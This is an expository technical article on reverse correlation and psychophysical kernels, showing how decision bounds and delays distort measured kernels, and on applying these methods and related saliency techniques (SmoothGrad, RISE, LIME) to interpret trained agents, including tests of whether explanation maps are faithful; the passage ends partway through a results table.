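People who judge a noisy moving pattern usually watch for a while before answering. Psychologists therefore compute a classification image for each moment, and call the result a psychophysical kernel:

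$$K(t)=E[s(t)\mid\text{choice 1}]-E[s(t)\mid\text{choice 2}]$$

Here $s(t)$ is the stimulus at time $t$, such as the net motion to the right. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018) worked out when $K(t)$ can be read as the weight that the observer gives to each moment, in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*.

They started from the drift diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions. The observer multiplies the stimulus by a weight $w(t)$, and adds the result and some internal noise to a running total. When the total reaches $+B$ the observer makes choice 1, and when it reaches $-B$ the observer makes choice 2. $B$ is called the decision bound. In this model the kernel is

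$$K(t)=\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{B}\,w(t)$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the stimulus.

The proof uses a property of random walks: if future inputs are as likely to push the total up as down, a total of $v$ reaches $+B$ before $-B$ with probability $(B+v)/2B$. This is 50% at zero and 75% halfway to the upper bound. Because this probability is linear in $v$, a stimulus $s$ at time $t$ changes the probability of choice 1 by $w(t)s/2B$, whatever the total was beforehand. The average stimulus at time $t$ is then $\sigma_s^2w(t)/B$ before choice 1 and the negative of that before choice 2. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the formula.

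Several conditions have to hold:

- The stimulus is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and constant variance.
- The observer has no bias towards either choice.
- The bound and the internal noise stay constant.
- The observer responds as soon as the total reaches a bound.
- The average at time $t$ includes only trials on which the observer has not yet responded.

The weights can vary over time in any way, and the amount of internal noise doesn't affect the kernel. The formula treats time as continuous, so it is an approximation for a policy that acts in steps. It works best when a single step changes the total by a small fraction of $B$.

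With a stimulus variance of 1 and a weight of 1, a bound of 20 gives a kernel of 0.1, and a bound of 40 gives 0.05. A smaller kernel can therefore come from a more cautious observer with the same sensitivity.

Okazawa and colleagues also analysed observers who add up the whole stimulus without a bound. These observers' kernel is proportional to the weights too, but its size depends on how long the stimulus lasts. Pooling trials of different lengths can therefore create changes over time that no individual trial contains.

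### How constant weights produce a changing kernel

In many experiments the stimulus lasts for a fixed time and the observer answers afterwards. Some observers reach a decision bound early and ignore the rest of the stimulus. If 40% of trials are already decided at some moment, the measured kernel at that moment is 60% of the value in the formula. The kernel therefore falls over time as more trials are decided, even though the weights are constant. This decline accurately reflects how often late inputs could still change the choice, but it doesn't show that the observer weights late evidence less.

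Letting observers answer whenever they are ready introduces a different problem, because seeing the stimulus and moving the eyes or hand both take time. Inputs that arrive between the decision and the response have no effect. These delays are hard to correct for because they vary from trial to trial, often by about as much as the decision time itself. In Okazawa and colleagues' simulations, delays with a mean of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds made the kernel fall over time when it was aligned to the start of the stimulus, and rise to a peak and then drop to zero when it was aligned to the response.

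The rise before the response occurs even without a delay. A decision ends when an input pushes the total over the bound, so the last inputs tend to be large and in the direction of the choice. The same kind of selection occurred in the braking example, where the average over starts had a large value at lag 0.

Observers may also need less evidence to decide as time passes. In one simulation, the bound started at 60 and fell to 30 after 400 milliseconds, and the kernel grew over time although the weights did not. Early evidence appears to have too little weight if the running total leaks away, and too much if two competing totals inhibit each other more strongly than they leak.

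These effects can also cancel each other out. Okazawa and colleagues kept the weights constant and produced kernels that fell, rose or stayed flat by changing only the delays and how fast the bound dropped. A flat kernel is therefore weak evidence that the weights are constant.

### Tests on people and a remedy

Their remedy is to fit an explicit model of the decision and check whether it predicts the kernel. In the first experiment, 13 people watched moving dots and looked towards one of two targets as soon as they had judged the direction. The researchers fitted four numbers for each person: the bound, the sensitivity to motion, and the mean and standard deviation of the delay. They fitted these using only the choices and response times, not the momentary fluctuations of the dots.

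The model fitted accuracy and response times closely ($R^2$ of 0.97 and 0.98). With constant weights, it also predicted the changes in the measured kernels fairly well ($R^2=0.57$) on the 3,389 trials with no net motion. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the fit had not used the fluctuations that determine the kernel.

In the second experiment, nine people decided which of two faces a changing picture resembled. The eyes, nose and mouth varied independently every 107 milliseconds, with masks in between so that people didn't notice the changes. The eyes had the largest kernel. All three kernels declined over time when aligned to the start of the stimulus, and peaked a few hundred milliseconds before the response when aligned to the response. A model with one constant weight per feature predicted the kernels with an $R^2$ of 0.74.

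A model that assumes constant weights could miss real changes, so the researchers also fitted a version in which the weights could change over time. On simulated data, this version recovered such changes from a few thousand trials. On the real data, the fitted weights were essentially constant in 12 of the 13 people in the first experiment and all nine in the second. In *Linear Integration of Sensory Evidence over Space and Time Underlies Face Categorization*, Okazawa, Sha and Kiani (2021) later applied the same approach to 13 observers. People relied most on the eyes to identify a face and on the mouth to judge its expression, but in both tasks they added up the evidence almost linearly over features and time.

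Weights do change in some experiments. Levi, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic and dynamic temporal weighting for perceptual decisions in humans and macaques*, showed three people and two macaques seven pulses of motion per trial. The early pulses carried most of the information about the correct answer in some sessions, and the late pulses did in others. Both species shifted their weighting towards the more informative pulses. A constant bound could explain a preference for early pulses, but not the shift to late ones. A policy might also learn to favour early frames if they were more informative during training, so an uneven kernel is not necessarily an artefact.

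### The same distortions in a policy

The following parallels are inferences from the human work, not results from experiments on policies.

| In people | Possible counterpart in a policy | Effect on the measured filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment before the stimulus ends | Recurrent state that settles early | Late observations seem to have less weight |
| Variable delay before the response | Held actions or frame skipping | The filter is blurred and shifted into the past |
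| Bound that falls over time | Action threshold that drops during the episode | Late observations seem to have more weight |

A recurrent state might settle early if the policy picks a lane at the start and then ignores new information. An experimenter can test for this directly by saving the state partway through an episode and running the policy from there on many different continuations. If it picks the same lane every time, the choice was already fixed when the state was saved. Nobody can restore a person's brain to an earlier state, so Okazawa and colleagues had to infer decision times from responses.

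With frame skipping, the policy chooses an action on, say, every fourth video frame, and the environment repeats it on the frames in between. If the policy uses only the frame on which it chooses, and the noise changes on every frame, counting every frame with the brakes on spreads the weight equally over lags 0 to 3, at a quarter of its true height. Counting only the frames on which the policy chooses an action prevents this. If the environment sometimes repeats an earlier action at random, the experimenter should record the action the policy chose, not the one the environment carried out.

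An action threshold could fall because the agent loses reward by waiting, or because the episode is about to end. The logits can also show that the threshold has changed and the weights haven't, if the noise has the same effect on the logit difference early and late in the episode but the policy acts on smaller differences later.

When these direct checks aren't possible, an experimenter can follow Okazawa and colleagues by fitting a decision model to the policy's choices and response times and checking whether the model predicts the measured filter. This works only if the model resembles what the policy does. A drift diffusion model suits one choice between two options, but probably not continuous steering.

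### When an action changes the next observation

Suppose a pedestrian appears on 10% of steps, independently each time. A policy brakes when one appears, and its memory keeps it braking for four more steps. The dashboard light is on whenever the car braked on the previous step, but the light does not affect the policy's actions.

| Feature | Average on braking steps | Average on all steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
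| Pedestrian in the current frame | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Light, switched on by the car's own braking | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Light, set by coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Braking turns on the light, and the policy's memory makes it likely to brake again on the next step. This makes the light look like the main cause of braking. It is on for 86% of braking steps, compared with 41% of all steps, and its correlation with braking is 0.76, against 0.40 for the pedestrian in the current frame. Whitening the current observation wouldn't correct this, because the pedestrian who set off the braking may no longer be in view. Adding earlier frames to a regression would reduce the light's weight without removing it, since the policy's response isn't a simple sum of past sightings.

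In de Haan and colleagues' example, the light showed a human driver's braking, but here it shows the policy's own braking, so the problem can arise even when the experimenter records the policy under test.

### Breaking the loop

One remedy is to add noise that doesn't depend on anything the agent does, let the agent keep acting in its world, and average the noise instead of the observations. Since nothing in the agent's past affects the noise, any relation between the noise and a later action that isn't due to chance must come from the noise affecting the action. The last row of the table shows this for the light.

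The drawback is that the noise can still reach later actions by both routes. Suppose a steering agent observes half its previous steering angle plus fresh noise $n_t$, and sets its new angle equal to what it observes. Then

$$a_t=n_t+0.5\,n_{t-1}+0.25\,n_{t-2}+\dots$$

The measured filter has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 although the policy has no memory. It correctly describes how a disturbance affects the agent in this world, but not how the policy uses past observations. Only the weight at lag 0 correctly describes the policy's own response.

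To measure memory alone, the experimenter can play a fixed sequence of observations with added noise to the policy and let its actions have no effect. The steering policy then has weights of 1, 0 and 0. The noise is essential because a deterministic policy that starts in the same state and receives an exact replay of its own episode repeats its actions, so the light is still correlated with the braking.

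Replay is unrealistic because the video doesn't respond to the policy's actions. The policy may brake while the video shows the car speeding up, and after a few such steps its recurrent state may be unlike any it reaches in normal use. Short sequences reduce the mismatch but can't reveal long memories. Some policies also receive their own previous action as an input. The agents in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, for example, received both their last action and their last reward. Replaying only the video leaves this feedback in place, so the experimenter has to fix or randomise those inputs as well.

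A third remedy is to start every noise sequence from the same recurrent state. The experimenter can reset the state before each sequence, or restore one saved from an ordinary episode and run thousands of sequences from it. The resulting filter applies only to that starting state, and the policy may respond differently in others. Comparing filters from several saved states shows how much they vary.

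The experimenter can also let the policy run and afterwards sort the data by the policy's state or behaviour at each moment. Sorting by behaviour needs no special access to the policy, but either kind of sorting can bias the filter. Earlier noise helped put the policy in that state, so selecting on the state also selects on the noise, as happened when the braking example included only the starts. The selection does not affect noise that arrives after the moment used for sorting.

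### Turning in fruit-fly larvae

Biologists have used these methods on freely moving animals, mostly with stimuli that the animals' movements could not change. A fruit-fly larva crawls forward in runs, and between runs it turns, sweeping its head from side to side. On a natural odour trail, its movements determine what it smells next.

In *Reverse-correlation analysis of navigation dynamics in Drosophila larva using optogenetics*, Hernandez-Nunez, Belina and colleagues (2015) removed this feedback. They used larvae genetically modified so that chosen sensory neurons respond to red light, and switched the light on and off at random over the whole plate, so a larva received the same signal wherever it crawled.

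In one study, researchers averaged the light that larvae received before each switch between running and turning. When the light-sensitive neuron was one that detects attractive odours, the light was on less often than usual before a larva stopped running to turn, and more often before it started a new run (2,752 switches). A neuron that detects a repellent gave the opposite pattern. Larvae without light-sensitive neurons showed no relation between light and switching (4,677 switches). Linear-nonlinear models built from these averages also predicted responses to new light patterns well.

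The larvae began to slow about one second before the recorded turn, so the decision probably came before the turn, which is the event the researchers used to align the average. A held action similarly delays the visible effect of a policy's choice.

Gepner, Mihovilovic Skanata and colleagues (2015), in *Computations underlying Drosophila photo-taxis, odor-taxis, and multi-sensory integration*, varied the brightness gradually, as a random walk with independent changes. Larvae respond mainly to changes in brightness, and if the brightness itself is white noise, an increase is usually followed by a decrease. An average aligned to turns would then show a decrease after each turn that came from the stimulus rather than the larva.

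The averages showed that larvae use about the last 2.5 seconds of the stimulus to decide whether to turn, and that the stimulus 0.6 to 0.8 seconds beforehand has the strongest influence. For ordinary light and attractive odours, the size of the turn depended on the previous 10 to 15 seconds. Earlier experiments in natural odour gradients could not separate these timescales. The model predicted the timing of responses to sudden changes in light fairly well, although most real responses lasted longer than predicted.

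Gepner and colleagues also varied light and a simulated odour at the same time. The product of the two filter outputs averaged 0.23 at the start of a turn, whereas it would average zero if two separate pathways each triggered turns. A model that adds the two signals and then applies a single nonlinear function fitted better, and it correctly predicted that conflicting changes in light and odour would largely cancel out.

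### Responses to touch in worms

Porto, Giblin and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse-Correlation Analysis of the Mechanosensation Circuit and Behavior in C. elegans*, used flickering light to activate a worm's touch neurons. The estimated filters settled after about 30,000 video frames, or roughly 30 animals. Activating the neurons in the front half of the body slowed the worms, most strongly after 0.2 seconds. A second random sequence gave nearly the same filter, and this check is easy to repeat on a policy. Worms that lacked a chemical needed for light to activate the neurons gave flat filters.

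Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation*, collected much more data, totalling 1,784 animal-hours, and automatically sorted it into nine behaviours. For six of the nine, the average light before the behaviour began differed significantly from chance. Reversals followed about three seconds of stronger light, while the fastest forward movement followed a decrease in light over about seven seconds.

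These averages include only the moments when a behaviour began, so some of the apparent sensitivity to decreases could come from that selection, as in the braking example. To test whether the patterns had a causal effect, the researchers played each one back to worms more than 13,500 times. Five of the six patterns made the matching behaviour more frequent, three of them significantly. The patterns therefore influence behaviour, but this doesn't establish that their exact shapes are the worm's weights.

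The researchers also computed a separate average for each of the 72 possible changes from one behaviour to another. Of these averages, 27 were significant, but none of those for changes out of a turn were. Light pulses and taps on the dish had no significant effect during turns either. *An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context-dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans* describes the same effect as a lower probability of reversing when the stimulus arrives during a turn. An average over all behaviours would have hidden this effect, which is a reason to compute separate filters for a policy's different states, such as driving straight and changing lanes.

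### Trained agents

A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no published action-triggered average or temporal kernel for a trained agent, though such work may exist. The closest match was *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), in which Wispinski and colleagues trained agents on the moving-dot task. The agents could answer "left" or "right", or wait for more frames. The researchers reset the agents' recurrent state before each trial.

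The agents were correct on 93.3% of trials, compared with 80.3% for the best possible use of a single step of motion. In about 73% of the recurrent units, activity built up at a rate that depended on motion strength. The activity before a response was most consistent with a threshold that fell over time. Okazawa and colleagues' results suggest that, if the weights are constant, a kernel aligned to the start of the dots would rise.

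Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents without recurrence. Their accuracy and response times were similar to those of the recurrent agents, but their internal activity suggested that they waited for one unusually strong sample of motion and acted on it. With a constant threshold, such an agent would have a roughly flat kernel when aligned to the start, like an agent that adds up evidence to a constant bound. Aligning to the response should distinguish the two, because the waiting agent's kernel would be confined to the last four frames, its only input, while the other agent's kernel would extend further back.

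Some of the agents acted three times per new frame of dots. Treating the three actions as independent trials would overstate the amount of data, because all three are based on the same frame. Trials with no net motion would provide the noise for both kernels, and the agents could complete far more of them than the 3,389 that Okazawa and colleagues had from people.

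## How these maps relate to saliency maps

Researchers who want to see what a trained agent responds to usually compute a saliency map rather than an action-triggered average. The two are closely related, because one popular saliency method is a form of reverse correlation and another uses a different calculation to estimate the same quantity as the action-triggered average.

### Saliency methods used on agents

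*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) sorts saliency methods into three families. Gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Modified propagation methods pass relevance scores backwards through the network using special rules. Perturbation methods alter part of the input and record how much the output changes, so they work without access to the network's weights.

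A gradient map of the brake logit gives the logit's derivative with respect to each pixel at one observation. These maps often look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they changed an image by an amount too small to see, the derivatives for one pixel changed a great deal, although the network classified every version correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged the effects of noise level and sample count by eye, and they acknowledge that the specks may accurately show what the network uses.

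They also found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a pale background and a pale ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. A map of absolute values marks pedestrians in both dark and pale clothes, but it doesn't show whether extra brightness makes braking more or less likely.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, were dissatisfied with gradient maps of game-playing agents and blurred small areas of the screen instead. Their score for the area around pixel $(i,j)$ is

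$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I'_{ij})\right\|^2$$

where $I$ is the current frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the same frame with that area blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits for all the actions. They blurred the frame around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. A separate map shows the effect on the agent's value estimate.

The score includes changes that don't affect the decision. If a blur raises all the logits by 2 in a game with six actions, the score is 12 although the action probabilities stay the same. Blurring also doesn't change an area of uniform colour, so it can't reveal that a car accelerates because the road ahead is empty.

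Greydanus and colleagues' agents had memory, but the blur changed only the latest frame. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and not the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements. But the agent had already seen the ball in earlier frames, so blurring it in the latest one might change little even if the agent relied on the ball's position. Adding noise to every frame and computing a filter for each lag could distinguish these explanations.

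Other methods hide whole objects. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to find the objects by template matching, which compares the frame with stored pictures. The experimenter covers or blurs each object and records the change in the output. This method takes only one run per object and gives results that are easy to read, but it misses anything that isn't on the list of objects.

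Chen and colleagues also use SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a score designed for agents:

$$\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the chosen action's probability falls after the change, and $D$ measures how much the relative probabilities of the other actions shift. If covering a pedestrian lowers the probability of braking from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions unchanged ($D = 0$), the score is 0.46. If $D$ is 1 instead, the score is 0.375. SARFA gives higher scores to features that affect the chosen action specifically, and a change that raises all the logits equally scores zero.

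### Random masks as reverse correlation

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of an image with dark patches, record the network's score for a class, and average the masks, weighting each by its score. A mask $M$ is 1 where the image remains visible and 0 where it is black. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{E[f(x\odot M)\,M(\lambda)]}{E[M(\lambda)]}$$

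where $\odot$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. If $f$ is 1 when the policy brakes and 0 otherwise, this is the average mask on braking trials, multiplied by the frequency of braking and divided by the share of the image that the masks leave visible. The map therefore has the same shape as a brake-triggered average of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives another reading: ignoring the smoothing of the masks' edges, $S(\lambda)$ is the network's average output when pixel $\lambda$ is visible.

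Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a 7-by-7 grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They avoid masking pixels independently because tiny scattered changes can mislead a network and because there would be too many possible masks. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, or about 82 and 163 per grid cell. These numbers are close to the V1 rule of thumb of 100 spikes per dimension, although that rule counts only trials with a response.

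RISE does not subtract the mean response from each response before scoring cells. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.9 when a pedestrian's cell is visible and 0.1 when it is dark, and each cell is visible half the time. The pedestrian's cell then scores 0.9, and every irrelevant cell scores 0.5. Subtracting the mean changes these scores to 0.4 and 0. It also reduces the random differences between irrelevant cells, so about 40% as many masks would give the same accuracy.

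Masking and Gaussian noise also measure different things. If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, Gaussian noise recovers each pixel's weight $w_i$, while masking measures the product $w_ix_i$ because it removes the pixel's whole value. A black pixel therefore scores zero under masking, whatever its weight. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying a gradient map by the image has the same problem, so the result can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

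### Why averaged noise gives a smoothed gradient

Let $x$ be a base observation, $z$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every component, and $f$ the response, such as a logit or a 1 for braking. The noise-smoothed output is the average response around $x$:

$$F(x)=E[f(x+z)]=\int f(y)\,p(y-x)\,dy$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise and $y$ runs over all possible noisy observations. Only $p(y-x)$ depends on $x$ inside the integral, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $p(y-x)(y-x)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

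$$\nabla F(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (y-x)\,f(y)\,p(y-x)\,dy=\frac{E[z\,f(x+z)]}{\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying the noise by the response, averaging, and dividing by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives the gradient of the smoothed output. For an action, this gradient equals the triggered average of the noise, multiplied by the action's frequency and divided by $\sigma^2$. The derivation doesn't require differentiating $f$, so the result holds even if $f$ has sudden jumps.

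If $f$ is differentiable, the gradient can also move inside the average:

$$\nabla F(x)=E[\nabla f(x+z)]$$

The right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. This step also works for networks of rectified linear units, whose logits have creases but no jumps.

A linear fit gives the same vector. Suppose an experimenter approximates $f(x+z)$ by $b+v\cdot z$, choosing $b$ and $v$ to minimise the mean squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $E[z\,f(x+z)]=\sigma^2v$, so $v$ is again $\nabla F(x)$. This is a Gaussian version of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's responses near one input.

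Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and this version of LIME converge to the same map. Their formula also covers correlated noise, for which it multiplies the covariance of noise and response by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix. This is the whitening correction from neuroscience, and *Single neuron computation* uses the same identity for neurons. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) give the result for independent noise and add that the map approaches the ordinary gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

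Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs. The two methods gave nearly the same maps with as few as 100 noisy inputs, far fewer than the theory required, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

The usual version of LIME instead divides the image into regions called super-pixels, removes random subsets of them, and gives more weight in the fit to images with few regions missing. Tan and colleagues show that with 20 super-pixels and the default setting, an image with half of them missing gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Repeated runs on the same photograph then pick out different regions as most important. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between their top 20 regions was only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

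### When the response is a hard choice

Suppose a policy has one input, acts if $x$ exceeds 1, and currently observes $x=0$. Its response is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Averaging gradients over noisy inputs still gives zero, because those inputs almost never land exactly on the threshold. But the noise sometimes pushes the input past the threshold, so the triggered average is positive.

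| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of inputs with the action | Average noise when the policy acts | Gradient of the smoothed output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 1.06 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.19 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.53 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 2.28 | 0.176 |

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step of this kind to show that averaged gradients can be wrong however many samples are taken. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the samples don't vary. Agarwal and colleagues state that SmoothGrad and the linear fit are equivalent for any function, but this policy is a counterexample. With noise of standard deviation 1, SmoothGrad gives 0 and the linear fit gives 0.242.

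The noise size therefore determines what size of disturbance the smoothed gradient tests. At $x=0$, a tiny disturbance has no effect on this policy, but a disturbance of about 1 often changes its action. The smoothed gradient is largest when the noise's standard deviation equals the distance to the threshold. It falls for larger noise because the average then covers wide regions where the response is flat.

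Changing the size of the noise can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose a score rises by 1 when input A exceeds 0.5 and by 4 when input B exceeds 3, and both inputs are zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the smoothed gradient is 0.48 for A and practically zero for B. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 0.13 for A and 0.32 for B. Both maps are correct, so a report should always give the standard deviation of the noise with each map.

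When there are more pixels, noise has to change the observation more to reach a distant threshold. Suppose a policy acts when the output of a filter with norm 1 rises by $t$. Independent pixel noise needs a standard deviation of $t$ to move the output by that much on a typical trial, and this moves the whole stack of 28,224 pixels by a distance of about $168t$. If the filter is uniform within blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, coarser noise with a single value per block can have the same effect on the output while moving the stack by only about $24t$. Large noise also pushes pixels out of their valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as one source of the specks that remain in SmoothGrad maps.

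### Steep but continuous responses

A differentiable response can still make a SmoothGrad map inaccurate. If a policy's logits are large, its probability of braking may jump from almost 0 to almost 1 over a very small range of inputs. Suppose the threshold policy's response rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 around 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, only about one sample in 4,100 lands in that interval, where the gradient is 1,000. A SmoothGrad map with 50 samples would be exactly zero about 98.8% of the time. In most of the other cases it would be 20, which is more than 80 times too large.

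The average of noise times response doesn't have this problem. With the same 50 inputs, it gives 0.242 with a standard error of about 0.08. SmoothGrad would need about 35,000 samples to be as accurate. Suh and colleagues call SmoothGrad's problem "empirical bias", because a typical finite sample looks consistent but gives the wrong answer. Using the difference between two logits instead of the probability avoids most of this bias, since the logits usually change more gradually.

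Suh and colleagues compared the same two estimators for training robots. Training needs the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and a simulated robot's contacts with objects cause jumps in the cost. Averaging noise times cost remains correct there, but *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes that estimator as notoriously noisy. The paper proposes testing for regions with jumps and switching estimators there. The same idea might work for maps of an agent's inputs, using gradients wherever the response is smooth.

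### The cost of doing without gradients

Averaging over noise is inefficient when the response is smooth. If a logit is almost exactly a weighted sum of its inputs within the range of the noise, one gradient gives all the weights. The average of noise times logit has a relative error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ inputs and $n$ samples, even after subtracting the mean, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 samples per input, or 2.8 million for the stacked frames.

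The upper limits that Agarwal and colleagues derive for the number of samples needed show the same contrast. The limit for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of $d$, while the limit for the linear fit has an additional factor of $d$.

| Method | What changes in the observation | Runs for one map | Gradients needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | Nothing | 1 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Noise on every pixel | About 50 | Yes |
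| Blurring, as in Greydanus and colleagues | One blurred spot at a time | 257 | No |
| Object masking | One hidden object at a time | One per object, plus one | No |
| RISE | Random dark patches | 4,000 to 8,000 | No |
| Linear fit to logits, 576 blocks | Noise on every block | 5,760 | No |
| Action-triggered average, 576 blocks | Noise on every block | 57,600 with the action | No |

The figures for the last two rows assume ten samples and 100 events per block. A run with a gradient takes two or three times as long as one without, which hardly affects the comparison. Blurring and object masking take little compute because they change one thing at a time, but for the same reason they can miss features that matter only in combination. For instance, if a policy brakes for either a pedestrian or a warning sign and both are in view, hiding just one has no effect.

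### What the neuroscience methods add

Noise averages work even when gradients are unavailable or meaningless. An outside tester may be able to send observations to an agent but see only its actions. Some agents include a planner or hand-written rules that can't be differentiated. A prompt factor with two settings, such as whether a request is polite, has no meaningful gradient. RISE also works without gradients, and it would benefit from the shuffling test used for triggered averages.

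SmoothGrad can summarise many observations as a triggered average does, because averaging its maps over a set of frames gives the same result as pooling the noise from all those frames. With either method, opposite effects in different frames cancel. Taking the absolute value of each map before averaging prevents this, but the average then shows only where the policy is sensitive, not in which direction.

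The fitted nonlinear function is a more important difference. In the threshold example, the binned curve shows that the response is a step at 1, which can't be inferred from the smoothed gradient of 0.242. The curve and filter together also predict responses to new noise, which a saliency map alone cannot do.

Spike-triggered covariance (STC) finds additional filters where a single averaged map would be blank. Gradients can do this with fewer samples if the experimenter examines them before averaging. For example, if the logit is $x_1^2$ and noise is added to a base input of zero, the gradients average to zero, but each one points along the $x_1$ axis. More generally, if a smooth logit depends on only three weighted sums of the pixels, every gradient is a combination of the same three lists of weights, so gradients at a few noisy inputs are usually enough to find the space those lists span.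 STC on 576 blocks would need tens of thousands of events to find it.

When the experimenter has access to the weights, the best approach is therefore to combine the two traditions. The experimenter can estimate the filter by using SmoothGrad on a logit difference, and measure the error of that estimate by resampling the gradients. The next step is to fit the nonlinear function and test its predictions on new noise, as a neuroscientist would. A few thousand ordinary runs are enough to fit the function.

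## Testing whether a map is faithful to the policy

A map can look sensible and still be wrong about what the policy uses. Researchers have several ways to check this, and a map can pass one test and fail another, partly because researchers have defined faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a map as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, and only if it predicts their effects to within a stated tolerance. A map may therefore be faithful for slight changes in brightness but not for removing a pedestrian. The definition also requires that the model was trained on inputs like those the interventions produce. This condition is hard for noise-based maps to meet, because few policies are trained on noisy frames. An experimenter can at least check how often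 the policy takes the same action on a noisy frame as on the clean one.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting held-out actions | The map is informative about behaviour on similar inputs | Which of two correlated features the policy uses |
| Deleting or inserting ranked features | The top features affect the output under that kind of deletion | Effects of other kinds of change |
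| Randomising the network's weights | The map depends on what the network learned | Errors in a map that does depend on the weights |
| Planting a known cause | The method can find causes of that kind | Causes that are harder to find than the planted one |
| Changing the state of the world | The object or event affects the action | Anything the experimenter didn't change |

### Predicting the policy's actions

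Predicting held-out actions is a weak test if the held-out data have the same correlations as the rest of the data. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the light-driven policy brakes for pedestrians. On the 100 recorded driving frames, this claim predicts the policy's action correctly 98 times. When separate coin flips determine the pedestrian and the light, the claim is right half the time.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues tested explanations on edited states. They trained three policies to play Crafter, an open-world game of gathering resources and making tools, and gave each policy different preferences. One, for example, lost reward for attacking monsters. A language model explained a policy's decision in words, and a second model derived five predictions from the explanation. Each prediction paired an edit to the game state with the action the policy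 should then take. The researchers ran the policy on the edited state to see whether it took that action.

Over 41 scenarios, the best existing approach, a dashboard of standard explanation tools, got 20% of its predictions right. A simple language-model baseline got 14% right, although its explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Kim and colleagues' method, which checks each claim by running the policy on edited states before including it, got 46% right. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without running the policy gave 18%. Kim and colleagues' method may have some advantage because it uses the same kind of state editing as the benchmark, and explanations that make only simple claims may be given easier tests.

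### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes the features that a map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled input and restores the highest-ranked features first. If the ranking is good, the output should recover quickly.

Deletion tests can give a correct map a low score. Suppose the brake logit is $3x_1+x_2$, with current values $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$. A gradient map or a noise average correctly gives $x_1$ three times the weight of $x_2$. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit by only 0.3, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so a deletion test ranks $x_2$ higher. A fairer test multiplies each weight by the change in its input and compares this predicted effect with the measured one.

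Huber and colleagues ran an insertion test on agents that play four Atari games by taking the action with the highest estimated value. The researchers scrambled each frame completely, by making it black or filling it with random pixels, and then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They tracked the value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage, which measures how good the action is relative to the situation. The score is the area under the recovery curve, averaged over 1,000 states per game. These are some of the results for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

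| Output and starting frame | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
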